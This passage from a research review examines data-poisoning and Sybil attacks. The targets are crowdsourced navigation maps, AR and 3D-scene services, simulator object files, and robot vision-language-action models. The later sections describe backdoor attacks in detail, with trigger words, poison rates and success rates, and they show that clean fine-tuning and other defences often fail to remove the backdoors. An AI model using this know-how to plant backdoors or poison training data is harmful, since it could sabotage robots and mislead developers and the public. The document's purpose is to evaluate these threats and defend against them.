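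A developer who saw only the finished robot might suspect a targeted attack, since the robot fails under one condition and may work normally otherwise. Inspecting the files would not show whether the fault was deliberate. Nobody had altered them, the operators had done the task correctly, and a saboteur who wanted this fault could have submitted the same recordings. Comparing contributors might help, because a flaw in the recording method should affect everyone who used it, but resale destroys the information needed to do so.

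A second experiment in the paper varied the share of flawed demonstrations, as a poisoning study varies the poison rate. The Maniformer team took 100 clean demonstrations of a block-transfer task and replaced 20, 50 or 80 percent of them with ones containing pauses and detours like those operators make when equipment is slow or awkward. With 80 percent replaced, the robot reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance and took 29 percent longer. With 20 percent replaced, it took 13 percent longer. Screening demonstrations only for task success would have accepted them all.

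The amount of wrong data did not always predict the damage. In a test-tube task, the team shifted the recorded joint angles in 75 of 100 episodes to imitate robots with faulty calibration. The model succeeded in 66.7 percent of trials, about the same as the 63.3 percent with clean data. When the remaining 25 episodes were shifted too, success fell to 26.7 percent. The team thinks the 25 clean episodes had served as a reference and the model had relied more on its cameras than on the joint readings. In another mixture, the shifts averaged out to zero across the dataset, but success was only 20 percent because the readings within each episode were still consistently wrong.

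These measurements come from real robots, so they are stronger evidence than a vendor's recollection of prices. But they cover only one model and a few tasks, and some rest on a single training run. The paper also advises recording data more carefully, which suits Yao, a listed sponsor that sells carefully recorded data.

### Networks that pay for coverage and maps

Some networks that pay contributors in cryptocurrency tokens publish their rules and penalties, which provide further evidence about fraud. Helium is a wireless network of hotspots owned by members of the public. Owners earn tokens through Proof of Coverage, in which hotspots send radio signals and nearby hotspots report receiving them. An owner can earn more from a poorly placed hotspot by claiming it is in a better location.

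Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023) acknowledges "widespread abuse" of this system. In January 2022 the community voted to let Nova Labs, the company behind the network, maintain a list of offending hotspots. Listed hotspots earn no coverage rewards, and other hotspots stop testing them and discard their reports.

According to RAKwireless, which makes hotspots, each cheat reduces what honest owners earn because the monthly pool of rewards is fixed, and a customer may plan a project around coverage that does not exist. The company has a stake in the issue because it depends on buyers trusting the network, but its reasoning follows from the payment rules.

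The defences can also hurt honest owners. Helium's *Denylist Beta* tells listed owners to check their stated location first and then ask for a review in a public chat channel. A later proposal by Zyvoloski would have cut an indoor Wi-Fi hotspot's trust score to 0.25 if an outside service placed it more than 200 metres from its claimed position, and to zero beyond 300 metres. Zyvoloski acknowledges that owners in sparsely populated areas may get lower scores, because the service estimates positions from surrounding Wi-Fi signals. HeliumGeek, a third-party guide, describes a further measure against people who faked locations in the areas that paid most.

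Hivemapper pays drivers for street images from dashcams, which are closer to robot training data. It relies mainly on satellite positioning to locate the cameras but also uses Helium as a cross-check. In an example from Hivemapper's *Why is location verification important?*, three cameras report locations along the same San Francisco avenue. Two detect some of the same Helium hotspots. The third detects none of the hotspots that the other two detected, so staff review its images before any reach the map.

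This check can work even if a hotspot's owner has lied about its location, because it compares different cameras' detections. But it needs other honest drivers on the same street, so Sybil accounts could defeat it, most easily on a quiet road.

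## Experiments on crowdsourced maps and shared 3D scenes

Researchers who plant false data know exactly what they planted and can measure its effects. Because they cannot ethically mislead the public, they work on empty roads, in closed test areas or in simulation, which makes their experiments somewhat less realistic.

### Simulated cars on Waze

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google since 2013, estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of its users' phones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) showed that 15 or fewer simulated phones could make Waze display a traffic jam that did not exist. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended a study first presented in 2016 that had raised the number of simulated phones to 1,000.

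Wang and colleagues tested the live Waze service, so they had to avoid affecting other drivers. With approval from their university's ethics board, they chose rural roads with hardly any traffic, worked in the early morning hours and continuously scanned the area for other Waze users. They stopped two tests because someone came near. Because of these precautions, the study cannot show how Waze would have treated the same data on a busy street during the day.

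One slow simulated car was enough to make the map show a traffic jam on an empty road. This worked on three kinds of road in Texas, then on 18 more roads in five other American states and British Columbia.

Where honest drivers are present, their reports compete with the false ones. To see how Waze settled such conflicts, the team sent a slow group and a fast group of simulated cars past the same point and varied their sizes. The speed on the map was not a plain average. Rearranged, the formula they inferred is

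*S* = (1 − *q*²) × *S*(larger group) + *q*² × *S*(smaller group),

where *q* is the smaller group's share of the cars. If three cars report 10 miles per hour and one reports 30, the plain average is 15, but the formula gives 11.25, because a quarter of the cars get only a sixteenth of the weight. This is a sensible way to stop one faulty phone from distorting the map. It also means that a party with enough Sybil accounts to form the majority almost silences the honest drivers. In one test, three slow simulated cars kept a false jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast ones, standing in for honest drivers, kept passing through.

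Waze also rerouted the researchers' own test user once a false jam made the usual road slower than a detour. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated cars crawled along a secluded Texas highway at night. The jam appeared within five minutes and stayed for the whole hour.

Google Maps imported invented accidents, roadworks and obstacles from Waze and displayed them without verifying them, though it did not display the false congestion. A developer can therefore receive false data through a partner even when nobody has attacked the developer's own service. The tests changed a map and the advice given to a human driver, but none of the false data reached a model that steers a robot.

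These results apply to an old version of Waze. The researchers informed Google before writing up the work in November 2014, and by October 2015 the app sent a user's position only while they were driving. After press coverage in April 2016, Waze disabled social features in old versions and encoded the app's messages, but the researchers decoded them within a day. Waze then began working with the researchers. It introduced verification by text message and removed identifiers that let strangers recognise a user from one trip to the next.

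Most of these changes address a different finding, that simulated cars could secretly follow real users. The researchers also got past the text-message check. They do not report retesting false congestion after the changes, so the published record does not show whether Waze fixed that problem.

### A graph of meetings

Wang and colleagues proposed detecting Sybil accounts by checking which devices had been physically near each other. Although a simulated car can report any position, it cannot receive a short-range radio signal from a phone in the next lane.

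When two phones report that they are near each other, the server sends one of them a random string of characters to broadcast over Wi-Fi. The other phone proves that it is close by returning the string to the server. In driving tests at about 65 miles per hour, this worked 98 percent of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 metres. The server records each success as a connection between the two devices, and repeated meetings strengthen it.

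Over time the connections form a graph. Real users meet many other real users. The owner of simulated devices can create any number of connections among them, but they connect to everybody else only through the real phones the owner carries around.

The server then needs somewhere to start trusting. It picks a few fixed points whose location it already knows, such as the public Wi-Fi networks of hotels, and lets trust flow outward from them. At each step a device passes all its trust to the devices it has met, in proportion to the number of meetings:

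*T*ₖ₊₁(*v*) = Σᵤ *T*ₖ(*u*) × *w*(*u*,*v*) / *W*(*u*).

Here *T*ₖ(*u*) is the trust that device *u* holds after *k* steps, *w*(*u*,*v*) is the number of times *u* and *v* have met, and *W*(*u*) is the total number of meetings *u* has had. The server stops after a few steps, because trust eventually spreads through the whole graph and the scores even out. It then divides each device's trust by its number of connections, so that busy drivers do not score highly just because they meet more devices. After so few steps, little trust has passed through the attacker's few real phones to the simulated devices, so the simulated devices rank at the bottom.

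The team could not get movement records for enough real drivers, so it tested the method on a simulated graph of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 Sybil devices. It scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen Sybil device ranks below a randomly chosen honest user, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the attacker connected all the Sybil devices through one real phone, the score stayed above 0.983, even if that phone had 50,000 connections to honest users. Reducing the ranking to guesswork took at least 500 real phones, or one for every two Sybil devices. Keeping 3,000 Sybil devices in the system with the score below 0.75 took 60,000 connections to honest users, spread over 500 real phones, which removes most of the advantage of simulating devices.

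Detection was weaker for small groups of Sybil devices, which matter because one simulated car was enough to make an empty road appear jammed. With only 20 Sybil devices the score was 0.90, which Wang and colleagues count as effective detection. But at that score, an administrator working up from the bottom of the ranking would have to check about 1,000 of the 10,000 honest users before reaching the average Sybil device.

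The scheme also has drawbacks for honest users. Their phones use energy on the checks, and some people never give the app permission to use Wi-Fi. In one set of results, the team treated the lowest-ranked 10 percent of devices, or 1,100, as Sybils. Only 1,000 were fake, so even with a perfect ranking the team would have mislabeled 100 honest users. The team suggests giving such accounts less weight in the traffic estimate until they have met another user, which is milder than a ban. The simulation also began with a graph that already connected 99.9 percent of honest users, so it provides little evidence about how the scheme would work in its first weeks or for people who drive on roads where they rarely meet anyone.

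### Google Maps, a simulated city and street cameras

*Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, 2022) used the method against Google Maps. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) lists that study among the successful attacks that changed real navigation services' traffic estimates in chosen areas without putting any device there. The Berlin artist with the handcart needed 99 real phones for a similar effect. As with Waze, the false data affected a traffic estimate, not a robot.

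Söderhäll and colleagues simulated how much such an attack would delay other drivers, since testing this on a live service would be unethical. They used a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over a day, half of them using a fictional navigation app, and ran 54 attacks that varied in place, length and time of day.

They report that Sybil accounts making up about 3 percent of the app's users across the city increased travel time by 20 percent on average. The Sybils made up 76 percent of users on the roads they targeted, and the app estimated each road's speed only from reports on that road. A citywide poison rate would not show this concentration. The 20 percent increase applies only to drivers whom the attack diverted, and only to the stretch where their route differed from the original one. The average driver in Ingolstadt lost much less time. In some rush-hour attacks, diverted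 drivers lost less time to traffic than they would have on their usual road.

The number of Sybils mattered only where honest users were also reporting. One Sybil was enough to divert a driver on three roads with no honest users, while three busier targets required between 4 and 12. The simulated app had no defences and no record of past traffic to compare with, so a real service might do better. However, Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had implemented a way to prevent or detect Sybil attacks. That statement may overlook Waze's text-message check, which was an attempt at prevention, but it suggests that the graph of meetings had not been adopted nine years after its publication.

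Any defence that examines only phones has trouble with an attacker who uses real ones. Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the graph-based defence in *Digital Eyes on the Road* and propose using cameras to check the road itself. They compared New York City's public traffic cameras with a commercial feed of GPS-based traffic data. For each camera, their software learned how the number of visible vehicles normally relates to the congestion the feed reports nearby. It raises an alarm if the feed keeps reporting more congestion than expected from the camera's vehicle count.

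The team simulated attacks by taking nine days of recorded data from Manhattan and raising the congestion figure, which runs from 0 to 1, for the last few days. An increase of 0.01 set off the alarm at 18.8 percent of cameras, 0.05 at 91.5 percent, and 0.10 at about 99 percent. An increase of 0.05 means traffic slows by 5 percent of its free-flowing speed, so a false jam big enough to send drivers on a detour should be easy to catch where there is a camera.

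The detection rates make the system look somewhat better than it would be in practice. The researchers left out 42 of 265 cameras because their feeds were so unstable that they could set off false alarms, and a city that installed the system would have to deal with those cameras. Most rural roads, where Waze was easiest to fool, have no cameras.

### False objects in a shared scene

An augmented-reality app draws virtual objects over the view from a phone's camera. For two people to see the same creature on the same table, their phones must use the same position for the table. Slocum, Zhang and colleagues call the common record that makes this possible the "shared state" in *That Doesn't Go There* (2024).

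The first phone films the table from several angles. The service turns the images into a map of 3D points, as in visual positioning for robots, and stores the creature's coordinates with it. When a second phone sends its own images, the service matches them to the map and returns the creature's position in that phone's view. The match can never be exact, because the second person stands somewhere else and the light has changed. The service therefore has to tolerate differences, so it can also accept an imperfect fake as a real view.

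Slocum and colleagues tested three services. Google's Cloud Anchor lets any user of an app add to a small shared scene, such as a room. Google's Geospatial API covers the world, but ordinary users cannot add to its map because it relies on Google's own street imagery. The researchers therefore tested only whether a user could view its objects without being at the location, which concerns privacy more than poisoning. Mapillary, a street-image service owned by Meta, accepts pictures from anybody. Mapillary gave the researchers permission, test accounts and a closed area, so the public did not see the false data.

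The researchers tried to leave a virtual object in a place without going there, by giving Cloud Anchor pictures of it. In 56 of 96 attempts, a user who later visited the real place saw the object there. When somebody had moved things around in the meantime, the attack succeeded in 48 of 96 attempts. Success depended heavily on the place. All 16 attempts worked at an outdoor barbecue, but only one of 16 worked in a garden, where honest users also had trouble adding objects.

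In a variant of this test, Slocum and colleagues added a visual cue to the false contribution and put the same cue in the real place. The object then appeared in 78 of 96 attempts. They report a rate of over 90 percent, which matches their counts only if the garden is excluded. The cue was a poor trigger because the object still appeared about half the time without it. The cue worked by giving the service more points to match, and no model had learned a hidden behaviour.

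The Mapillary tests used data most similar to the scans that feed robot maps. In one test, researchers swapped the recorded locations of pairs of image sequences. Mapillary accepted all 15 sequences because it checked the pictures for undesirable content but not whether they matched their recorded locations. In another test, the researchers edited a stop sign into several photographs of a street that had none. Mapillary's software recognised the sign and placed it on the map.

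Mapillary had no augmented-reality viewer, so the team built one from the company's open-source software to see what a user would experience. In that viewer, a sign saying it was safe to dig appeared beside an underground gas pipe. The false locations and stop sign got into a real company's system, but the dangerous result occurred in the viewer the team built. None of these tests involved a robot or Niantic's map.

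As a defence, the researchers tried a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view and so can help distinguish a room from a flat picture of it. They trained a neural network to make this distinction using colour and depth images from a headset, with 12 scenes for training and three new ones for testing. The network had a precision of 84 percent and a recall of 80 percent. These are probably averages over real and fake scenes, since the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is lower than it would be if both figures were for a single class.

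In their talk slides, Slocum and colleagues call such mitigations easy and effective. That overstates the performance of a classifier that makes this many mistakes on three rooms, and in the paper they call for further investigation. The method also needs a depth sensor, which many phones lack. It would not help on Mapillary in its present form, because contributors upload finished image files and the service never receives a depth reading.

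The other proposals are mostly untested. A service could accept additions only from trusted users, weigh contributors by their past behaviour, or require images with a protected record of where they were taken. It could also ask for more views from different distances, which would inconvenience honest users, or employ local moderators, which would be expensive. Slocum and colleagues informed Google and Meta of their findings but report no fixes, so their success rates are best read as describing the services in 2024.

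### Corrupted photographs and Gaussian splatting

Visual positioning needs only scattered points, but a simulator for training robots needs a whole scene that it can render from any angle. Gaussian splatting has become a popular way to build such scenes from photographs. It represents the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, size, rotation, opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle.

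Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poison-splat*, explain how the software fits the blobs. It starts with a set of photographs *V*ₖ and the camera positions *P*ₖ from which people took them. It renders the current blobs 𝒢 from each of those positions, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the total difference:

minimise over 𝒢: Σₖ *L*(*R*(𝒢, *P*ₖ), *V*ₖ),

where *R* produces the image and *L* measures how far it is from the photograph. During this process the software adds blobs where the fit demands more detail and deletes those that have become almost transparent. As in imitation learning, a false example pulls the result toward the false thing.

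Lu and colleagues altered photographs so that the software would need far more blobs, and therefore more memory and time, without trying to put anything false in the scene. In extreme cases the reconstruction used up all the available memory. They assumed an attacker who could change every photograph of a scene. That assumption fits a commercial service where one customer uploads the whole set better than it fits a public square, where one contributor's photographs are mixed with those of many others. The tests used standard collections of 3D scenes and involved no robot.

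In *RemedyGS* (2025), poisoned photographs more than doubled graphics memory use. Limiting the number of blobs blurs the rest of the scene, because the altered areas take blobs away from it. The paper's defence instead identifies poisoned images and repairs them, which brought resource use back to about normal. *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) removes the poisoned detail with a filter during reconstruction and also worked with a second splatting program. Both defences target wasted computing. Neither was built to detect a well-made picture of a nonexistent wall, which need not use extra blobs.

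*StealthAttack* (2025) adds a false object to a scene. The object is meant to appear from one chosen viewpoint while every other view stays the same, so a person who checked the reconstruction from a few angles would probably miss it. The paper covers two kinds of attacker, one of which also changes the training process, something a person who only contributes photographs could not do. A robot moving through the scene would see the object only from around the chosen viewpoint. The experiments measured images and did not test what a robot would do.

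*ComplicitSplat* (2025) goes further by showing that camouflaged content in a splatted scene can mislead other models that use images of it. Those models interpret images but don't control robots. The remaining step is short, because *SplatCtrl* (2026) connects this kind of scene directly to a robot's controller. None of these studies has yet given such a robot a scene built from poisoned photographs.

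### A false shape that reached a robot

One experiment with shared 3D material did end with a real robot failing at its task, although the poison was not in an image. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the ready-made objects that developers download for robot simulators. Each object has one shape that the simulator draws on the screen and a simplified one that it uses to calculate contact. The two shapes legitimately differ because exact contact calculations are slow.

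Xu and colleagues changed only the object's contact shape. A robot trained with such an object learns to grip something that looks like a mug but does not feel like one. The developer does not notice, because testing uses the same simulator and false shape. The attacker needs only an account on a site that distributes objects, not access to the developer's software. On one such site, people outside the company had contributed 2,268 of 3,358 models, and users had downloaded them more than 4 million times.

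In simulation, robots trained to pick up household objects succeeded 89 percent of the time with the false shapes. When the researchers restored the true shapes, success fell by 56 percentage points. It fell from 100 percent to zero in a drawer-opening task and by 26 points in a cube-moving task. With a physical robot and three real objects, success fell by about 62 points on average.

The experiment covers only three objects, but the effect is large and the researchers observed it on hardware. The objects are not strictly crowdsourced sensor data, because somebody has to prepare their contact shapes. But like crowdsourced data, they reach developers from strangers through a shared site, and a developer who turned public scans into simulator objects would also need contact shapes for them.

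The site reviews that Xu and colleagues examined cover malware, copyright and file format. The team tried to detect the false shapes with geometric statistics and automated visual inspection, but neither was sufficient because genuine shapes also differ from their pictures by widely varying amounts. They exposed the fault by replacing the false shape with the genuine one, and a developer who can get the same object from a second, independent source could make the same comparison. Without a second source, a few trials with the real object should reveal a fault this large.

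## Experiments on robots trained from poisoned demonstrations

False episodes affect a robot more directly than a false map does, because the robot learns to copy the movements in them. Since 2025, several research teams have mixed false episodes into training data and tested the resulting robots. In most of these experiments the robot worked about as well as usual until a trigger appeared, then failed or did something else. However, the teams assumed attackers with very different powers, some far beyond those of a person who contributes recordings.

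### How a rare association survives training

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA model with 450 million parameters and two parts. The first is a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, that turns the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles into a set of numbers, *o*. The second is an "action expert" of about 100 million parameters that turns *o* into the robot's next 50 movements. The team trained only the action expert and kept the vision-language model fixed.

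To train the action expert, the software takes 50 recorded movements *A* from an episode and mixes them with random noise *ε*:

*A*′ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*,

where τ sets the proportions. The action expert *v* learns to separate the noise from the movements by minimising

‖*v*(*A*′, *o*) − (*ε* − *A*)‖²,

averaged over all the episodes. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, leaving movements that suit *o*. Nothing in the formula checks whether the recorded movements were right.

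Now suppose that an attacker supplies a share *p* of the episodes, and that all of these contain a trigger found in no honest episode. Every training example with the trigger then has a wrong movement, and every example without it has a right one:

P(wrong movement | trigger) = 1 and P(wrong movement | no trigger) = 0,

however small *p* is. In the Maniformer team's experiment with a hidden block, one image came with two different answers, so the model could only guess. Here the trigger shows which answer applies, and the model can fit the honest and the poisoned episodes at once. Tests without the trigger draw only on what it learned from the honest episodes, so its normal performance can look unchanged.

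A small *p* still makes the association harder to learn. Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction

(1 − *p*) × *g*(honest) + *p* × *g*(poisoned),

where *g* is the change that each kind of example would make on its own. At a poison rate of 1 percent, the honest examples have 99 times the weight. A scene with the trigger looks much like one without it but calls for a different movement, so the two changes often conflict, and the honest examples can undo what the poisoned ones taught. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call this gradient interference. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured it in ordinary training at a poison rate of 1 percent. The two changes conflicted in 68 percent of comparisons, but on average only mildly. The mean cosine of the angle between them was −0.10, where −1 means exactly opposite and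 0 means unrelated.

A backdoor works more reliably when the wrong movements in the poisoned demonstrations are consistent. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SmolVLA on poisoned episodes for five tasks. The attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the wrong movements followed a common pattern, and about 71 percent when they were random. With random movements, the robot's success rate without the trigger also fell from 91 to 75 percent. Contributors who submit careless demonstrations for a reward are therefore more likely to make a robot clumsy than to give it a backdoor.

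### Three episodes among 320

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how few poisoned episodes it takes to put a backdoor in SmolVLA. An operator recorded 400 episodes of a low-cost robot arm picking up a blue Lego brick from a random spot and placing it on a black square. The researchers used 320 episodes for training and set aside the other 80 for checking. They trained one model on the clean episodes, then trained three copies of it further, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes to the 320 (poison rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 percent). Each poisoned episode paired an extra word in the instruction with a movement to one fixed pose.

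Each of the three models made 120 attempts on the real robot, 30 with a normal instruction and 90 with an instruction that contained the trigger word. An attempt succeeded only if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

With normal instructions, all three models succeeded about half the time. With the trigger word, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 27.8 percent of attempts, the model trained with one poisoned episode succeeded in 6.7 percent, and the model trained with three never succeeded. The word always appeared in the same place in the poisoned instructions, but it had a similar effect anywhere in the sentence.

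The two poisoned models failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera compared the joint angles that each model predicted with those recorded in the 80 held-out episodes, scaling the results so that 1 meant the smallest error in any condition and 0 the largest. With the trigger word, the model with three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 because it sent the arm to the fixed pose and kept it there. The model with one poisoned episode scored 0.94, the same as with normal instructions. Its arm still moved roughly as the task required but rarely completed it.

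### How much the result proves

The result with three episodes is convincing for this robot and task. If the true success rate had been even 5 percent, the probability of 90 failures in a row would have been only about 1 percent. The arm also went to the pose demonstrated in the poisoned episodes, which is hard to explain without the poisoning.

The result with one episode is weaker. The abstract compares the 6.7 percent success rate with roughly 50 percent for normal instructions, but even the unpoisoned model succeeded only 27.8 percent of the time when given an unfamiliar word, as Bühler and Schutera acknowledge among the study's limitations. It is fairer to compare models given the same word, where successes fell from 25 in 90 attempts to 6 in 90. Chance variation between attempts would rarely produce so large a gap, but the researchers trained only one model at each poison rate, so variation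 between training runs could account for part of it. The joint-angle score also does not indicate that the arm was moving toward the fixed pose.

The evidence that poisoning left normal performance intact is also weaker than it looks, because each model made only 30 attempts with normal instructions. At a success rate near 50 percent, two sets of 30 attempts can differ by about 25 percentage points by chance, so the attempts could have missed a substantial decline. The joint-angle score is better evidence, since it stayed at about 0.94 in all three models.

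Bühler and Schutera attribute the low clean success rate to the time limit, random brick positions, limited computing power and hardware noise. Shukor and colleagues reported 90 percent success on a similar Lego task when the brick lay in positions from the training episodes, and 50 percent when it lay in new ones. Those scores include credit for partly completed attempts, so their robot may have been no better than Bühler and Schutera's. A low clean success rate can help an attacker, because the owner of a robot that drops the brick half the time has little reason to investigate another failure.

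Bühler and Schutera then extrapolate their result to the community data that Shukor and colleagues used to train the original SmolVLA, about 22,900 episodes in 481 datasets. One percent of that is roughly 230 episodes, or about five datasets of average size. They say nobody knows whether the effect would hold at that scale. The estimate of 230 could be too high, since in language models a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples has worked on models of very different sizes. It could also be too low, because the experiment had one task, one workspace and one operator, while the community data varies in all three.

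The experiment also poisoned a later stage of training than the one where community data would be used. Bühler and Schutera added the false episodes in the last round, with no fine-tuning on clean data afterwards.

Shukor and colleagues also processed the community data in ways that the experiment did not reproduce. They selected datasets by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. Many of the instructions were vague or missing, so they had another model write short new ones from sample images and the original text. Rewriting the instructions might well remove a trigger that depends on an odd word, but nobody has tested this. It would not affect a trigger in the images or in the robot's pose. Simply checking whether each episode completed its task should also have caught these particular poisoned episodes, because the arm never delivered the brick.

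### Four other attacks

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who trains the model on a customer's behalf and can therefore change the training method as well as the data. The researchers tested the attack in simulation, mostly on OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The poisoned models completed about 96 percent of tasks without the trigger and almost none with it. For comparison, the team also tried only mixing poisoned examples into the training data, but the resulting models could not do any task, with or without the trigger. Later teams created backdoors in OpenVLA by mixing in poisoned data, so this failure is probably due to how the BadVLA team set up the comparison.

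An attacker may want to control what a robot does, not just make it fail. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents BackdoorVLA, an attack that makes the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. In an experiment on a real arm, the normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate, and one of the attacker's tasks was to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin. The robot carried out the attacker's task in half of the trials with the trigger. In simulation, the attack's success rate averaged 58 percent over three models, but only 28 percent on the longest tasks.

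Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter training data but knows nothing about the model. They poisoned 10 percent of each small dataset, which contained 100 episodes of one task, and tested five models on a real arm. The trigger was the arm's starting pose. When the arm started in that pose, the robot failed at least 89 percent of the time on every task. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' success rates stayed within four percentage points of those of unpoisoned models.

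In November 2026, Huang and colleagues reported an attack that redirects a robot to another task by poisoning 1 percent of its training demonstrations, or five in 500. Their attacker knows the model in detail and controls its training. In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78 percent of trials, averaged over four models. On a real arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones, it completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials. The poisoned model completed 48 of 80 normal trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an unpoisoned one.

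| Study | Attacker's access | Poison rate | Tested on | Success without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Supplies episodes | 0.3% and 0.9% | Real arm | About 50% | Robot fails: 93.3% and 100% (72.2% if unpoisoned) |
| *BadVLA* | Runs the training | Not given | Simulation | About 96% | Robot fails: 96–99% |
| Li and colleagues (AttackVLA) | Supplies episodes | 4% | Simulation; real arm | 61–88%; 60% | Robot does attacker's task: 58%; 50% |
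| Guo and colleagues (State Backdoor) | Alters episodes and sets the arm's starting pose | 10% | Simulation; real arm | 46–90%; 79–97% | Robot fails: 43–90%; 90–98% |
| Huang and colleagues | Alters episodes and runs the training | 1% | Simulation; real arm | 72–93%; 60% | Robot does attacker's task: 78%; 57.5% |

Success in the last column can mean either that the robot failed at its own task or that it completed the attacker's. The second is much harder to achieve, because the robot must approach, grasp, carry and release the right object in order. In 80 real-world trials by Huang and colleagues, the robot failed at its own task 72 times but completed the attacker's only 46 times. Some of those 72 failures would have happened anyway, since the same model failed 32 of 80 trials without the trigger.

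When Li and colleagues raised the poison rate from 4 to 10 percent, the attack's success rate rose by 11 percentage points on one model and hardly changed on the other two.

The figures from Guo and colleagues need some caution. They report running 100 trials for each task, but they give success rates such as 80.4 percent, which 100 pass-or-fail trials cannot produce. The figures may be averages over several sets of trials. In simulation, they report an attack success rate of about 45 percent for two older, simpler models on long tasks, although the same models failed more than half of those tasks without any trigger. The attack score there evidently leaves out some failures, and the paper's definition does not explain which.

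Scores for the same attack also vary widely between teams. In simulation, BadVLA made robots fail nearly every time, both in its inventors' tests and in those of Li and colleagues. Guo and colleagues got between 54 and 76 percent on a real arm. When Chen and colleagues restricted the attacker to supplying data, BadVLA's success rate for a chosen action was 13.1 percent on one group of simulated tasks, and the robot's normal performance also collapsed. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) re-ran earlier attacks on SmolVLA and scored the movements the model predicted for single held-out images. State Backdoor succeeded on 86 and 74 percent of images in two tasks, and BadVLA on 38 and 82 percent. Two attacks with a poison rate of 2 percent did not take hold reliably.

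Some of this spread comes from differences in robots, tasks and scoring. But most of these teams were also presenting a new attack, and had more reason to tune it than to tune the attacks they compared it with.

### What the defences achieved

Most of the defences these teams tried either clean the robot's visual and audio input while it is working or repair the model after training. None of the five teams in the table tested a way to find and remove the poisoned episodes before training, and Bühler and Schutera tried no defence.

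Degrading the camera images did little to stop the attacks. BadVLA still succeeded about 98 percent of the time after heavy image compression and 94 percent after the strongest noise. In the one group of simulated tasks where Huang and colleagues tested defences, their attack's success rate fell from 86 percent to 75 percent with compression and 73 percent with blurring. In Guo and colleagues' tests, compression reduced the robot's normal success more than it hindered the attack, which was predictable because the trigger was a pose rather than something in the picture.

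Li and colleagues focused on defending the instruction, because their trigger combined a phrase with an object. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on OpenVLA. Small random changes to the text and added noise in the images had no effect. A language model prompted to flag suspicious instructions cut the success rate to 55 percent. Adding a warning to do only normal tasks cut it to zero, but the robot then failed every normal task.

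Guo and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, which deletes parts of the network. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and normal performance declined. They also tried Semantic Shield, a training method that directs a model's attention to the meaningful parts of an image. The average attack success rate fell from 90.0 to 89.7 percent.

Fine-tuning on clean data is the most relevant defense for crowdsourced recordings, since many developers do it anyway. The BadVLA team fine-tuned poisoned models on new groups of tasks, and average attack success remained above 90 percent. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on clean demonstrations for 5,000 steps, which lowered attack success from 86 to 73 percent. The normal success rate also fell, from 95 to 90 percent, so some of the apparent improvement may be a general loss of skill.

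In both of those studies, the attacker controlled the training and used that control to keep clean data from weakening the backdoor, which a contributor of episodes cannot do. The experiment by Guo and colleagues is closer to the contributor's position, and its result is more encouraging. The learned response survived a little fine-tuning but gradually weakened as fine-tuning continued.

They ran that experiment to test a legitimate use of the same effect. The owner of a dataset can plant a harmless response in it and later check whether somebody else's robot shows it. In their tests, the check picked out the right pose from a list of candidates about 97 percent of the time. Data vendors who complain that customers resell their recordings could use this as evidence that a model was trained on those recordings, provided the model's owner had not fine-tuned it for too long.

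### How close the experiments come to an anonymous contributor

Someone who uploads episodes to a large shared collection controls only those episodes. They do not choose the model, the training method or the filters, and cannot know what other data the developer will add.

By that standard, *BadVLA* and Huang and colleagues study a different threat. Their results apply to people who download a finished model from a stranger or pay an outside company to train one. Li and colleagues come closer, since their attack works by adding episodes to otherwise normal training. However, they drew poisoned episodes from every task in the dataset. They also chose how long to train each model, which a contributor can't control, partly based on how well the attack worked, and found that training for too long weakened it.

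Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only the data during training but has physical access afterwards, such as a maintenance technician who resets the arm. The share of poisoned data is also large. In the SmolVLA community collection, 10 percent would be about 2,300 episodes, or 48 of the 481 datasets at average size. The 4 percent that Li and colleagues used would be about 900 episodes, or 19 datasets. One party could upload that much through Sybil accounts, but would find it hard to go unnoticed.

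Bühler and Schutera's attacker needs the least, but their experiment better represents a hobbyist who downloads one small public dataset for one task than a company that trains on a large mixture. The hobbyist's dataset could realistically contain three bad episodes in about 320, and the hobbyist might not do any further training on clean data.

A comparison by Huang and colleagues gives the best indication of what data alone can do at a low poison rate. They ran two earlier attacks, one of them BackdoorVLA, by mixing 1 percent poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training data. Averaged over four models, the robots completed the attacker's task in only 13 percent of trials under one attack and 15.5 percent under the other. But they failed at their own task in about 80 percent of trials with the trigger, compared with about 13 percent for unpoisoned models. At a 1 percent poison rate, a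 contributor seems much more likely to break a robot's behaviour than to take it over. Without the trigger, the poisoned models did about nine percentage points worse than published results for clean models, a drop that a developer might notice with careful testing.

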